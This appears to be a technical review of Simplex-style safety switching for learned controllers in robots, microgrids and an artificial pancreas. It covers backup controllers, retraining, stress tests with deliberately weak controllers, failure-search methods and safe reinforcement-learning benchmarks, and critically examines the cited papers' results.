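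The required number of steps follows from the proof. If the backup multiplies the squared distance from its goal by at most β at each step, it needs

τ ≥ (ln δ − ln d₀)/ln β

steps to reduce that distance from d₀ to δ. With β = 0.8, reducing it to a tenth takes 11 steps.

Mao and colleagues multiply every safety limit by a number η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.7, a limit of 12 centimetres becomes 8.4, and the backup takes over when the plant reaches the smaller limit. The space between the two limits allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving. In their published algorithm, the network regains control as soon as the plant is back inside the smaller limits. The algorithm has no extra gap like the rover's, so the two controllers could alternate quickly.

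### Computing a backup at the moment of need

The pendulum's backup uses one linear model for all states. Such a model can be badly wrong for a robot that walks from a firm floor onto ice. Both designs therefore compute a new control law from the latest sensor reading, together with a region in which the proof applies, called a patch.

The computer first updates the linear model for the current state s(k). It then sets a goal part of the way back to the centre of the safe region,

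s* = χ·s(k)

where χ is usually between 0 and 1. If the robot's body is 8 centimetres too low and χ = 0.5, the backup aims for 4 centimetres too low instead of trying to correct the whole error at once. Finally, an optimisation program finds a control law that moves the plant towards s* without leaving the patch, and a patch that stays within the safety limits. Cao and colleagues report that this takes between 0.01 and 0.04 seconds. Their computer repeats the calculation continuously while the network is driving, so that a recent control law is ready when the switch comes.

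The proof assumes a bound on the difference between the model and the real plant within the patch. The theorem therefore covers only events whose effect stays within that bound, though Mao and colleagues claim assured safety against "unknown unknowns", events that nobody could have predicted or modelled. They acknowledge that the bound may not hold in bad weather or on rough ground, and add a mechanism that estimates the mismatch during operation and issues a compensating command when it becomes too large. The proof also assumes that the plant is exactly on the inner boundary when the backup takes over, but a plant sampled at intervals will usually be slightly beyond it.

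### Choosing what to learn from

When the backup takes over in Cao and colleagues' design, the training program replaces the network's action in the sample with the backup's. Their learned controller adds the network's output to that of a fixed linear control law, so the program first subtracts the linear law's output from the backup's action and stores the remainder as the action the network should have produced. This method, filtered training, failed badly in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment.

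Mao and colleagues keep two replay buffers, one for the network's own experience and one for the backup's. The share of each in a training batch depends on how close the plant is to its limits. Out of a batch of L samples, the number that come from the backup's buffer is

min{L, ⌈L·(ρ₁·V(s) + ρ₂)⌉}

where V(s) = sᵀPs is small near the centre of the safe region and reaches 1 at its edge, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are chosen constants, and the brackets mean rounding up. With ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, a batch of 100 contains 10 of the backup's samples when V is 0.1, and 65 when V is 0.65. At the edge, the whole batch comes from the backup. This prevents the problem that may have affected the microgrid, in which a few important samples disappear among a million ordinary ones.

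As published, however, the algorithm stores the network's sample only if the next state is within the inner limits. The action that took the plant across them, and so caused the switch, never enters either buffer, although the Neural Simplex Architecture concentrates on exactly that sample. Mao and colleagues' network learns how to return inside the limits but gets no direct evidence about which of its own commands led outside them.

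### Experiments with robots

Cao and colleagues first trained a network to balance a simulated pole on a cart, varying the friction and adding random forces. They then set the friction outside the training range to imitate a real plant that differs from the simulator. They compared three systems from the same starting states after two to five episodes of further learning. The original network and a network that had continued learning without a backup both left the safe region, while the complete system, with the backup, stayed inside it.

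Both papers also use a real four-legged robot. The network had learned to walk at 0.6 metres per second in simulation, and had to walk at 0.35 metres per second on the real robot. It trained there for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, five minutes in total. With the backup available, the robot stayed within its limits on height, speed and direction in all the episodes that Cao and colleagues show, including the first. Networks trained only in simulation, or trained further on the robot without a backup, did not.

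These results are mostly evidence about the backup. The evidence of learning comes from the 20th episode, in which both teams switched the backup off and the robot still walked safely. This is encouraging after five minutes of practice, but 15 seconds of walking puts only a very loose upper limit on the failure rate.

Mao and colleagues also tested the complete system against disturbances that had not occurred in training. They tried three combinations of dropping a load of about 4 pounds onto the robot's back, kicking it, pushing it from the side and interfering with its commands, and the robot stayed safe each time.

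In another experiment, after 4,500 episodes of learning, a simulated robot had to pass four waypoints on rough ground with patches of ice. Two learned controllers without a backup fell or hit something after at most one waypoint. Two earlier designs with a backup, including the Neural Simplex Architecture, got as far as the second. Mao and colleagues' backup completed the course alone in 55.5 seconds, using 26,818 joules. With the learned controller added, the robot took 45.3 seconds and used 21,742 joules, about a fifth less of each, so in this case the learned controller did more than imitate the backup.

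The comparison is less informative about the retraining methods. If the earlier designs' backups assumed firm ground, ice would have invalidated their safety proofs, whatever the networks had learned. Mao and colleagues write that these designs treat the network as a black box, which is true of traditional Simplex but not of the Neural Simplex Architecture. The results appear to come from one run per method.

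They tested the individual parts of their design on a simulated pole and cart. Learning from the backup's samples made training faster and more stable, and raised the final reward. The special batches made the network safer in an environment where difficult states were rare. The backup took over less often as training went on, and only rarely after the 50th of 100 episodes. Both designs succeeded, which suggests that filtered training can work with off-policy algorithms when the backup is good at the task, although neither paper compares filtered training with penalising the network's own actions.

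### Forgetting

A neural network can lose an old skill while it learns a new one, because the same weights serve both. Cao and colleagues rely on the replay buffer to prevent this, since samples of earlier situations keep appearing in the training batches. This works only while the old samples remain in the buffer. A rover that records ten samples a second fills a buffer of one million in about 28 hours of driving. If it spends that time in one corner of a building, the buffer will contain only samples from that corner. Setting aside part of the buffer for samples from the initial training would avoid this.

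Phan and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to reveal such forgetting, because the 10,000 retraining runs started all over the obstacle field. The totals also don't show whether the eight remaining failures are among the original hundred. If any are new, retraining damaged behaviour that had been safe. Both networks started from the same 1,000 positions, so comparing their runs one by one would show whether this happened.

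### When the plant changes

A worn motor, a heavier load or a new floor changes what each command does. Old samples then become misleading because they record how the plant used to behave. Discarding them speeds up adaptation but makes the controller more likely to forget old skills.

A network can still work after the plant changes. Damare and colleagues disconnected the diesel generator, alone or with the battery, while the network was controlling the voltage. The voltage dropped by only about 0.1 percent and stayed within its tolerance. They also ran the network for the first configuration in the second. It reached the target voltage in all 100 runs, but its average deviation was 4.7 times as large as in the first configuration. Retraining could recover some of that lost precision.

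The safety components may need updating more urgently than the network. If their model is outdated, the shadow-mode program will penalise the wrong actions and the decision module will block the wrong ones. Phan and colleagues leave this problem to future work and plan to borrow from L1Simplex. Damare and colleagues derived a separate certificate for each configuration, and retraining the network does not correct a certificate that no longer fits.

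### Testing a retrained network

The safety proof still holds after retraining, but earlier measurements of the network's performance, or of how often it needs the backup, no longer apply. After 20,000 updates, the rover's network was safer than before but had a lower average return. Someone who judged it only by its unrecoverable actions would have missed the lower return.

The choice of test states also matters. Damare and colleagues tested their retrained networks on the dangerous states used for retraining. The networks passed when m was 3 or 4, but failed on some of the states when m was 2. Damare and colleagues do not report a new search for dangerous states. An update that corrects eight known errors may create others, which only a new search would find.

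For the pendulum and the pancreas, the ten-step simulation before each hand-back briefly tests the updated network, but from only one state. A more thorough procedure would freeze a copy of the updated network, test it in simulation from the old starting positions, new ones and the states that caused recent switches, and install it only if it did better than the current version. The current network could stay in control during the tests. It could repeat its mistake until they finished, so this procedure would give up the immediate correction that Phan and colleagues want, but the backup would catch the mistake each time.

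## Deliberately weak controllers as stress tests

Researchers test safety switching and retraining with deliberately weak controllers because a well-trained controller rarely triggers the switch to the backup. Damare and colleagues ran their microgrid controller from 100 starting states in each of three configurations, and it never triggered a switch. The runs therefore couldn't show whether the switch worked, and they gave the retraining program nothing to work on.

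### Four kinds of test controller

| Test controller | How it goes wrong | What it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | Makes many mistakes because training stopped early | Switch, hand-back and retraining |
| Constant or random | Ignores the plant's state | Switch only |
| Attacked through its inputs | Behaves well except in states that a search has picked out | Switch and retraining, on a good network's rare mistakes |
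| Trained to fail | Earns its reward by breaking a safety limit | Gaps in the switching condition |

A constant controller always pushes in the same direction, so it tests much the same part of the boundary every time. A random controller's commands vary more, but in a plant that settles by itself, such as the microgrid, they may partly cancel out and never bring the plant near a limit. Neither controller can be used to test retraining, because neither can learn.

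The attack on the microgrid's network found very few dangerous states, and the backup handled all of them. The test was small, but it tested the backup against mistakes made by a competent controller.

A controller trained to fail would be the most demanding test, because its training would reward it for exploiting any mistake in the switch. The artificial pancreas has such a mistake, since its recoverability test can miss a dangerous dose that the pump delivers while glucose is rising. An under-trained network might never give such a dose then, but a network rewarded for causing low glucose could well learn to. This kind of test would best suit the safety argument, which is meant to hold for any commands, but neither Damare and colleagues nor Phan and colleagues tried one.

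### A controller that only raises the voltage

Damare and colleagues used a constant controller to test whether their switching condition acts too early. This dummy controller outputs the same two values whatever the state of the microgrid, driving the voltage up towards the limit of 494.4 volts. They started it 100 times from random voltages within 1 percent of 480 volts, with only the solar panels and the grid connection in use.

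The switch came after 127.4 steps on average, at 492.1 volts, 0.46 percent below the limit. Without the backup, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 steps, so the switch had a lead of 2.8 steps, or about 9 milliseconds. In the conference version of the paper, Damare and colleagues repeated the test with a neural network as the certificate. That switch came after 128.1 steps, at 492.3 volts, which reduced the lead to 2.1 steps.

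Both leads are short, but they depend on how fast the dummy controller raised the voltage. The voltage rose by about 0.11 volts per step on average over the whole run, but it covered the last 2.3 volts in 2.8 steps, or about 0.8 volts per step. At the average speed, those 2.3 volts would have taken 21 steps, and a switch at the same voltage would have looked far too cautious. However, the condition also depends on the command, so it might have let a gentler controller get closer to the limit. Testing a few dummy controllers with different speeds would have shown whether it does.

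The test also covers only the upper limit, but the failure that Damare and colleagues plot for their attacked network is a drop below the lower limit. One strength of the test, which Phan and colleagues' experiments appear to lack, is that it ran on a detailed simulator while the switching condition came from a simplified model, so a serious error in the model could have shown up as a late switch.

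### The under-trained pendulum

Phan and colleagues write that many reinforcement learning algorithms can be considered to have "solved" the inverted pendulum problem. Their controller trained with penalties for a million steps had no failures in testing, so for the retraining experiment they stopped training another network after 500,000 steps.

They ran this network with its backup from 2,000 random starting states. The backup took over in 28 runs and was in control for 4,477 steps in total, an average of about 160 in each of those runs. The network received one update per step. They then tested the original and updated networks without the backup from the same 1,000 starting states. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 976 to 0.

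A network that fails in 976 of 1,000 test runs should cause a switch almost every time, yet 1,972 of the 2,000 runs had none. Retraining probably worked almost immediately. At the original failure rate, the first 30 runs alone would have produced about 29 switches, more than the total for all 2,000, so the network must have started to improve within the first few dozen runs.

The paper gives only partial support for this. It reports that just one of the 28 switches happened in the last 1,000 runs, but does not give the timing of the other 27. The explanation is right if they came in a burst at the start. If they were spread over the first 1,000 runs, the untrained network would have gone about 37 runs between switches, which is impossible at a failure rate of 97.6 percent unless those runs started from much easier states than the test runs. The paper describes both sets of starting states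 only as random. A list of the runs that contained a switch would settle whether the explanation is right.

Even if retraining worked that fast, the samples collected during operation may not have caused the improvement. Thirty runs of at most 500 steps add at most 15,000 samples to a buffer that already held 500,000, so the early updates would have used mostly old samples. The network was also only halfway through a training run that produces a controller without failures when completed, so a few thousand more ordinary updates might have helped just as much. Phan and colleagues compared retraining with further ordinary training for the rover, but not for the pendulum or the pancreas.

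### The under-trained pancreas

Phan and colleagues stopped training their artificial pancreas controller after 107,000 steps. The controller took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. They justify using such a poor controller by noting that simulated patients often differ from real ones.

Under-training is an imperfect substitute for that situation, because a mismatched network has had plenty of practice, but on the wrong patient. It may make fewer and more systematic mistakes than an under-trained network, such as slightly overdosing everyone who is unusually sensitive to insulin. The decision module's model may be wrong about the same patients, in which case the module would fail to block some of those doses. The experiment does not test this.

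With the backup available, 250 of the first 400 runs included a switch, and none of the following 9,600 did. When tested without the backup, the retrained controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, and its average return rose from 824 to 2,402. Here the switches and the test results are consistent, since a controller that always fails should cause many switches before it improves.

The 9,600 runs without a switch are stronger evidence than the 1,000 test runs. Without switches there were no updates, so all 9,600 runs tested the same finished network. By the rule of three, its failure rate from such starting states is probably below about 0.03 percent.

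However, the paper's figure of 61 updates, given in both the main text and the appendix, is too low. Its procedure makes one update for every step under the backup, so the 250 runs with a switch must have produced at least 250 updates. The paper may have left out a "K", since it abbreviates the rover's 71,000 updates to "71K". With 61,000 updates, the backup would have been in control for an average of 244 steps in each run with a switch, which is plausible given 160 for the pendulum and 156 for the rover.

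If 61 updates turned a controller that always failed into one that never did, retraining is extremely efficient. If the number was 61,000, that is more than half the number of steps in the initial training, and the experiment looks much more like finishing an interrupted training run.

### What the weak controllers leave untested

An under-trained controller makes frequent mistakes, so it should test the switch in many different situations. The test is more thorough the more often the switch occurs. Even if the backup succeeded in all 28 pendulum runs, it might fail in up to 10 percent of such cases. For the pancreas, 250 successes would lower that maximum to about 1.2 percent. Phan and colleagues do not report how many of these runs broke a safety limit, and rely on the proof that none could. They also seem to have used the same equations for the plant and for the decision module's predictions.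 If so, a poor controller could expose a programming error in the switch, but not an error in the model.

The results are weaker evidence about retraining a good controller. The pancreas controller failed from every starting state tested, so the retraining program did not have to search for its mistakes. A competent controller may fail only beside one obstacle or at one combination of speed and heading. The plant may not reach those conditions for months, and when it does, the few new samples must change the network's behaviour there without making it worse elsewhere.

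The better controllers gained less. Retraining multiplied the average return of the under-trained pendulum and pancreas controllers by 2.7 and 2.9. The microgrid's network was already good, and with all three power sources connected, retraining shortened the time to reach the target voltage by 13.4 percent and reduced the average deviation by about 6 percent. The rover's network started out better than the two under-trained controllers but still had 8 failures after retraining, whereas they had none. The tasks differ in difficulty, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the starting level, but it gives no reason to expect retraining to remove a good controller's few remaining failures as easily as it removes the many failures of a bad one.

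### Weak versions as guides to rare failures

Weak controllers can also help test a strong one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used earlier, weaker versions of a controller to predict where the final version would fail. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing. In a typical case, the final controller trained for about 275,000 runs and then fell once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester who chose starting poses at random would need more runs than the training took.

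Their method has three steps:

1. During training, record the starting condition of each run, how far training had progressed, how much exploration noise was added, and whether the run failed.
2. Train a second neural network to predict the probability of failure from these records.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random, run the final controller from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeat until it fails.

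The other task is a racing simulator in which the starting condition is the shape of the track and a failure is any collision with a wall. The table gives the expected number of runs needed to find one failure, taking the median across five separately trained controllers.

| How the tester picks starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| By repeating those that failed in training | no help | 10,000 |
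| By prediction from weaker versions | 5 | 33 |

In the median case, the predictor reduced the number of runs by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues explain why this can work with a simplified formula. Suppose the probability of failure is

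f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g measures how difficult the starting condition x is, and h measures how weak version θ of the controller is. If an early version falls in 20 percent of runs from one pose and 2 percent from another, a version ten thousand times as reliable falls in 0.002 and 0.0002 percent. The early version reveals which pose is harder after a few hundred runs, while the final version would need far more. The tester does not have to know h at all, because it does not change the order of the poses.

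Real controllers do not follow this formula exactly. The method assumes that weak versions fail in ways related to the failures of the final one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the two kinds of failure look nothing alike. The weak versions also must not be too weak. If a controller fails from every starting point, its failures cannot be used to identify the difficult ones. Uesato and colleagues therefore discarded the beginning of training, when the controllers failed very often. For the humanoid, this was roughly the first quarter. Phan and colleagues' pancreas controller, which failed in all 1,000 of its runs, would be useless for this purpose.

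Repeating the starting conditions that failed in training is simpler, but a controller may learn to handle those conditions and still have other weaknesses. One of the five humanoid controllers repeated none of the old failures but could still fall.

Uesato and colleagues also found that reliability does not improve steadily during training. They tested 50 versions of the humanoid controller, saved at regular intervals, in 160,000 runs each. The failure rate rose and fell between versions, and the final version was not a safe choice. This gives another reason for doubt about the under-trained pendulum, because a network stopped after 500,000 steps may have been performing unusually badly at that moment, and a few thousand updates of almost any kind would then have improved it.

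A search that favours difficult starting conditions exaggerates the failure rate, but the tester can correct for this. If the search picks a certain kind of pose ten times as often as chance would, each failure from such a pose counts as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, from 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. However, the search will rarely try a pose that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, so an estimate from a limited number of runs will often be too low.

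### Do weak and strong versions fail in the same places?

Later work has improved the search and begun to test the assumption behind it. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also train a failure predictor on the runs from training. Their tool, Indago, takes one starting condition and changes the details that most affect the predicted probability of failure, such as the position of a parked car, instead of generating many random conditions and picking the one with the highest predicted risk. On a parking task, a humanoid and a simulated self-driving car, Indago found 50 percent more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling method, and more varied ones.

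Biagiola and Tonella start from the intuition that conditions that make a controller fail during training remain critical for the finished one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *DreamTest* by running the finished controllers again from recorded conditions. In the parking task, 91 of the 4,547 repeated runs had a different outcome, with 71 recorded failures becoming successes and 20 recorded successes becoming failures. The failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 percent.

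These rates imply that about 116 of the repeated runs had originally failed, and about 45 of those failed again. The finished controller thus failed in roughly 39 percent of the places where an earlier version had failed, but in only about 0.5 percent of the others. Old failures are therefore a very good guide to where the finished controller fails, but an incomplete one, because nearly a third of its roughly 65 failures were in places where an earlier version had succeeded. Some of the changes in outcome may be due to chance, such as exploration noise in the original runs. The earlier versions were also fairly competent, with a failure rate of 2.6 percent, so the overlap in failures could be much smaller for a controller as weak as the under-trained pendulum controller.

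Xu and colleagues' own method, DreamTest, uses more of the training record than Indago. Indago learns only from the starting condition and the outcome, whereas DreamTest learns a model of each step, including what the controller would do. It then uses this model to simulate several runs from a new starting condition and combines the predicted failures into a score. With the same number of real simulator runs, the best version of DreamTest found 29 percent more new failures than the best competing method for parking, 22 percent more for the humanoid and 79 percent more for a self-driving car. These counts exclude repeats of known failures, which earlier evaluations did not always exclude. DreamTest still depends on weak versions of the controller, because its model learns the controller's behaviour from runs recorded throughout training and never uses the finished controller.

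None of these three papers uses a backup controller, but their method would suit a system that has one. Penalised training already produces a record of blocked commands, and a predictor could use it to learn which states are likely to make a nearly finished network trigger the switch. Engineers could then start the complete system in those states, retrain the network while the backup is in control, and search again with a new predictor. This would test the retraining on the rare mistakes of a good controller, which tests with the under-trained pendulum and pancreas controllers cannot do.

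## What control benchmarks show about safety and performance

A safety switch can reduce a plant's performance by slowing it down or stopping it short of its goal, but it can also improve performance by preventing accidents that would end the plant's work. Benchmarks, the standard tasks researchers use to compare controllers, provide evidence of both effects. But a raw score combines the performance lost to safety with the performance lost to a particular method's shortcomings.

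### What a limit costs and what a method wastes

Let J_r(π) be the average return of a policy π, J_c(π) the average amount of unsafe behaviour in a run, and d the largest amount that the designers accept. The best return attainable under this limit is

J*(d) = the maximum of J_r(π) over all policies with J_c(π) ≤ d

If J*(∞) is the best return without any limit, then J*(∞) − J*(d) is the price of the limit, which every method has to pay. Most methods lose more than that. Suppose a learned controller runs with a safety filter that enforces the limit, and J_F is the best return that any learned controller could earn with the same filter and backup. If the actual combination earns J, its total loss is

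J*(∞) − J = [J*(∞) − J*(d)] + [J*(d) − J_F] + [J_F − J]

The brackets contain the price of the limit, the loss from a cautious test or a weak backup, and the loss from poor learning.

In an invented example, Phan and colleagues' rover can reach its target by three routes. A corridor 0.5 metres wide takes 4 seconds at top speed, but it leaves only 0.15 metres on each side, which breaks the 0.2-metre safety limit. A second corridor, 4 metres long and 0.9 metres wide, takes 5 seconds and leaves a safe 0.35 metres on each side. A detour over open ground takes 9 seconds. The safety limit therefore adds 1 second. But the switching test requires 0.41 metres of clearance at top speed, so the decision module limits the rover to 0.67 metres per second in the wider corridor. This caution adds another second, making the drive 6 seconds. If the network never learned to use the corridor and takes the detour,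 poor learning adds 3 more, so the safety limit accounts for only 1 of the 5 seconds lost.

Each method can be plotted as a point, with violations on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The curve J*(d) gives the highest return possible under a violation limit d. It never falls towards the right, because a looser limit rules out fewer policies. Only a move along this curve trades safety for performance. A method below the curve could gain return without more violations, and its vertical distance from the curve is the return lost because of the method rather than the limit.

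Nobody knows the true curve for a realistic task, so researchers compare methods with the best ones tried so far. This usually overstates how much performance is lost to safety, because learning under a limit is harder and the best known safe policy may be far from the best possible one. The plot also doesn't show how much of a method's own loss comes from caution and how much from poor learning. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the filter and try better controllers, or keep the controller and change the filter, as Kim and colleagues did in their hallway experiment.

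### Safety Gym and running costs

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks for measuring whether a learner respects safety limits both during and after training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its 18 main tasks. In each, a simple point-like robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while surrounded by a few or many dangerous objects. The layout changes at random in every run, so unlike Phan and colleagues' rover, a robot cannot succeed by memorising one obstacle field.

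Depending on the task, unsafe events are entering a marked area, touching a fragile vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button or hitting a moving object. Each step with at least one such event adds 1 to the run's cost, and the run continues. The limit applies to the average cost per run. If the limit were 25, a robot could spend 25 steps in a forbidden area in every run, or 250 steps in one run out of ten and none in the other nine. The Simplex guarantee is much stricter because it allows no violation at any step. Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite, also adds up violations as a cost separate from the reward.

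Ray and colleagues prefer a limit to a fixed penalty in the reward because designers cannot tell in advance which penalty will produce the safety they want. One remedy is the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty λ during training:

maximise J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d), with λ rising while the cost is above d and falling while it is below

The table gives their results for all 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. They scaled the scores so that ordinary PPO gets 1. "Violation" is how far the final policy exceeds the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

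| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods almost kept to the limit but lost two thirds or more of the return. Nobody has shown that their policies are close to the best safe ones, so safety may not require losing that much performance in these tasks.

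Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it, and conclude that Constrained Policy Optimization performs poorly. However, their plot shows that it found a reasonable compromise between return and violation. Choosing at random between the two TRPO policies before each run, in proportions that gave a violation of 0.59, would give a return of about 0.73, or perhaps slightly more. Constrained Policy Optimization got 0.78 at the same violation, although nobody had specified that level.

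These scores are now dated, and results from 2026 are mixed on whether safety reduces performance. In GS and colleagues' car task, adding a safety constraint to PPO made it exceed the safety budget less often but miss its goal more often. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the method that was always safe also performed best.

Safety Gym is a poor test of Simplex designs. It supplies no verified backup, and its marked areas do not physically hinder the robot, so the most rewarding route often leads through them. Ray and colleagues also warn that methods that correct individual commands can be sensitive to how a task scales those commands.

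### Benchmarks with a model

A filter that predicts the plant's next state needs equations for the plant, which some benchmark suites provide. The thesis *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* presents safe-control-gym, a suite that covers methods from both control engineering and reinforcement learning. It supplies explicit models and can add disturbances. Researchers can therefore compare a hand-designed controller with a learned one on the same plant, then deliberately introduce errors into the model.

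*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways to keep a learner within a set of verified actions:

- Replacement exchanges an unverified action for a safe one, which may come from a backup controller or be a random choice from the verified set. A Simplex switch is replacement with a backup.
- Projection picks the verified action closest to the proposal.
- Masking offers the learner only verified actions, so it cannot propose any other.

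The system sometimes limits which method can be used. If a robot can only turn left, turn right or stop, there may be no sensible way to decide which of two safe actions is closer to the unsafe one, and projection is then impossible. If the computer has no time to work out the whole set of verified actions, it cannot choose from that set at random, so replacement has to use a backup.

The 2022 experiments used a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and the controller had to hold each one steady. The filter verified an action if the plant would stay in a set of states from which some action could always keep it safe. All three methods stayed safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. A penalty for triggering the filter improved training further.

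Replacement did best even though it ignores the action the learner proposed, while projection preserves as much of that action as possible. One possible reason is that the goal in both tasks is a resting point well inside the safe set, so a safe action that pushes the plant back towards the middle often helps with the task too. In a task whose goal lies beyond a narrow gap, the same action could push the plant away from the goal.

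The definition of "unsafe" also affects what a perfect safety record means. According to the survey, practical designs often guarantee only that the system will not cause a violation itself. A parked car that another driver hits would then count as safe.

### The microgrid: a learned controller that needed no help

A combined system can be compared with the backup alone to show what the learned controller adds, and with the learned controller alone to show how much the filter reduces performance. Damare and colleagues made both comparisons on their microgrid in 2022, running the network and the backup from the same 100 starting states in each configuration. Settling time is the average time until the voltage is within 1 volt of its 480-volt target, and deviation is the average error after that.

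| | Settling time, network | Settling time, backup | Deviation, network | Deviation, backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
| Configuration 2 | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Configuration 3 | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The network settled the voltage about a third faster and held it almost four times as precisely, even though each of its commands arrived one time step late. The difference in settling time is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 6 to 10 milliseconds. The backup never took over, so the filter neither reduced nor improved performance. These runs therefore show only that a good controller can work inside a safety filter without losing performance.

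The network's speed advantage over the backup depends on starting within the range used in training. When runs started outside that range, the network took 108.7 milliseconds to settle in the first configuration and 118.2 in the second, slightly longer than the backup took from ordinary states. Damare and colleagues did not run the backup from the wider range, where it might also have been slower. When they varied the power setting, which had been fixed in training, the network still settled in 77.1 and 81.2 milliseconds.

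### Control timing: when a check improves performance

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a safety check seems to have made the learned controller better at its task. The controller outputs each command together with the time until the next one. The plant holds the command until then, so long intervals reduce communication and computing, but an unstable plant can fall over during a long interval.

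Before each command, the check uses a simplified model to predict the plant's tilt at the end of the interval. If the tilt would be too large, a linear backup takes over with the shortest interval. During training, the learner loses 100 points for each intervention. The table gives the average interval in seconds. The classical rule uses the backup's control law and picks the longest interval that a stability calculation allows.

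| Plant | Trained with check and penalty | Trained with neither | Classical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.202 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.212 |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.080 |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 0.302 | 0.310 | 0.040 |

On the three smaller plants, removing the check and the penalty shortened the interval by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. On the cart, the controller trained without them did worse than the classical rule. The check also kept the cart and the smaller quadrotor closer to their targets. A plausible reason is that long intervals are very risky early in training. Without a check, a learner that tries them fails quickly and goes back to short ones. The check lets it keep trying long intervals until it learns when they work.

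The experiment removed the check and the penalty together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Another comparison suggests the check matters. Haroon and colleagues kept the same prediction but used it only for a Lagrangian penalty, without overriding any commands. The intervals were 21 to 52 percent shorter than with the check, and the controller broke a hard limit in up to 35 percent of cases. A test with the check but no penalty would help separate their effects.

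Without the check, the 12-variable quadrotor's interval was slightly longer, which is evidence against a general benefit, although its average tilt in one direction roughly doubled. The trained controller never triggered the check on this plant, which was fortunate because the backup was not safe. At the shortest interval, a deviation in the linear model can grow by 19 percent with every backup command, or almost eightyfold in a second. Haroon and colleagues deliberately kept this backup to see how the method works without a proof, so the result is weak evidence about filters with a sound backup.

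Long intervals also reduced accuracy. Over a 50-second run, the root-mean-square tilt of the pendulum was about 5 degrees, compared with 0.2 degrees for the backup alone at its shortest interval. The cart strayed by 23 centimetres instead of 1, and the smaller quadrotor by 37 centimetres instead of 2. This may be acceptable if communication needs to be limited, but someone who wanted precise control would prefer the backup.

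Haroon and colleagues' theorem does not establish their claim that the design has no hard violations by construction on the three smaller plants. They prove only that an overall measure of deviation does not grow under the backup, and they acknowledge in the appendix that this does not keep the tilt below its limit. The check also predicts tilt and, where relevant, position, but it does not test whether the backup could recover from the complete predicted state. It may therefore accept a state in which the pole is at an acceptable angle but falling too fast to save.

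The choice of algorithm also mattered. On the pendulum, PPO reached an interval of only about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for the best off-policy result. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, however, PPO worked and off-policy SAC almost always failed, so neither study supports a general preference for on-policy or off-policy algorithms.

### Two machines in a laboratory

Nesti and colleagues tested a Simplex design on physical machines. In both cases, the network and the safety software run on one chip under a hypervisor, a program that lets two isolated operating systems share a computer. If the network's side crashes, responds late or is attacked, the safety side can keep running.

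The pendulum is a pole at the end of a rotating arm. The network was trained in simulation and sends a command every 4 milliseconds. The backup takes over when the state leaves a certified ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, and hands control back when xᵀPx falls below 0.1, about a third of the way from the centre to the edge. In the run shown, somebody pushes the pole, the network drives it towards instability, and the backup stabilises it and later returns control to the network.

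The trip to the network and back, including the network's own calculation, was short on average, but the slowest of 10,000 measurements finished only 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline. The times ranged from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds. To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues also left out the prediction of the next state. Their monitor therefore reacts only after the pole has left the ellipsoid, so the usual proof does not apply. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they never saw a command carry the pole too far in one step. They varied the model's parameters by 5 percent and found no state on the ellipsoid's edge from which the backup failed. These are good reasons to expect the design to work, but they do not supply the missing step of the proof.

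The rover drives along a 20-metre corridor with two bends. Its network, trained with DDPG, receives three distances from a lidar and commands speeds of up to 1 metre per second. The safety software limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second when the rover is near a wall and to 1 metre per second when it is closer, and stops the rover when it is closer still. Normal driving resumes automatically after a speed limit, but after a stop a person has to confirm before the network may continue.

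The network never commands more than 1 metre per second, so neither speed limit affects it in normal use. In an ordinary run, the rover reached the end without a stop, and the filter did not reduce performance. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety software triggered a stop within one 0.1-second lidar period. In a simulated attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved from side to side, probably because the network had never been trained at such speeds. The speed limits slowed the rover near the walls, and it still reached the goal.

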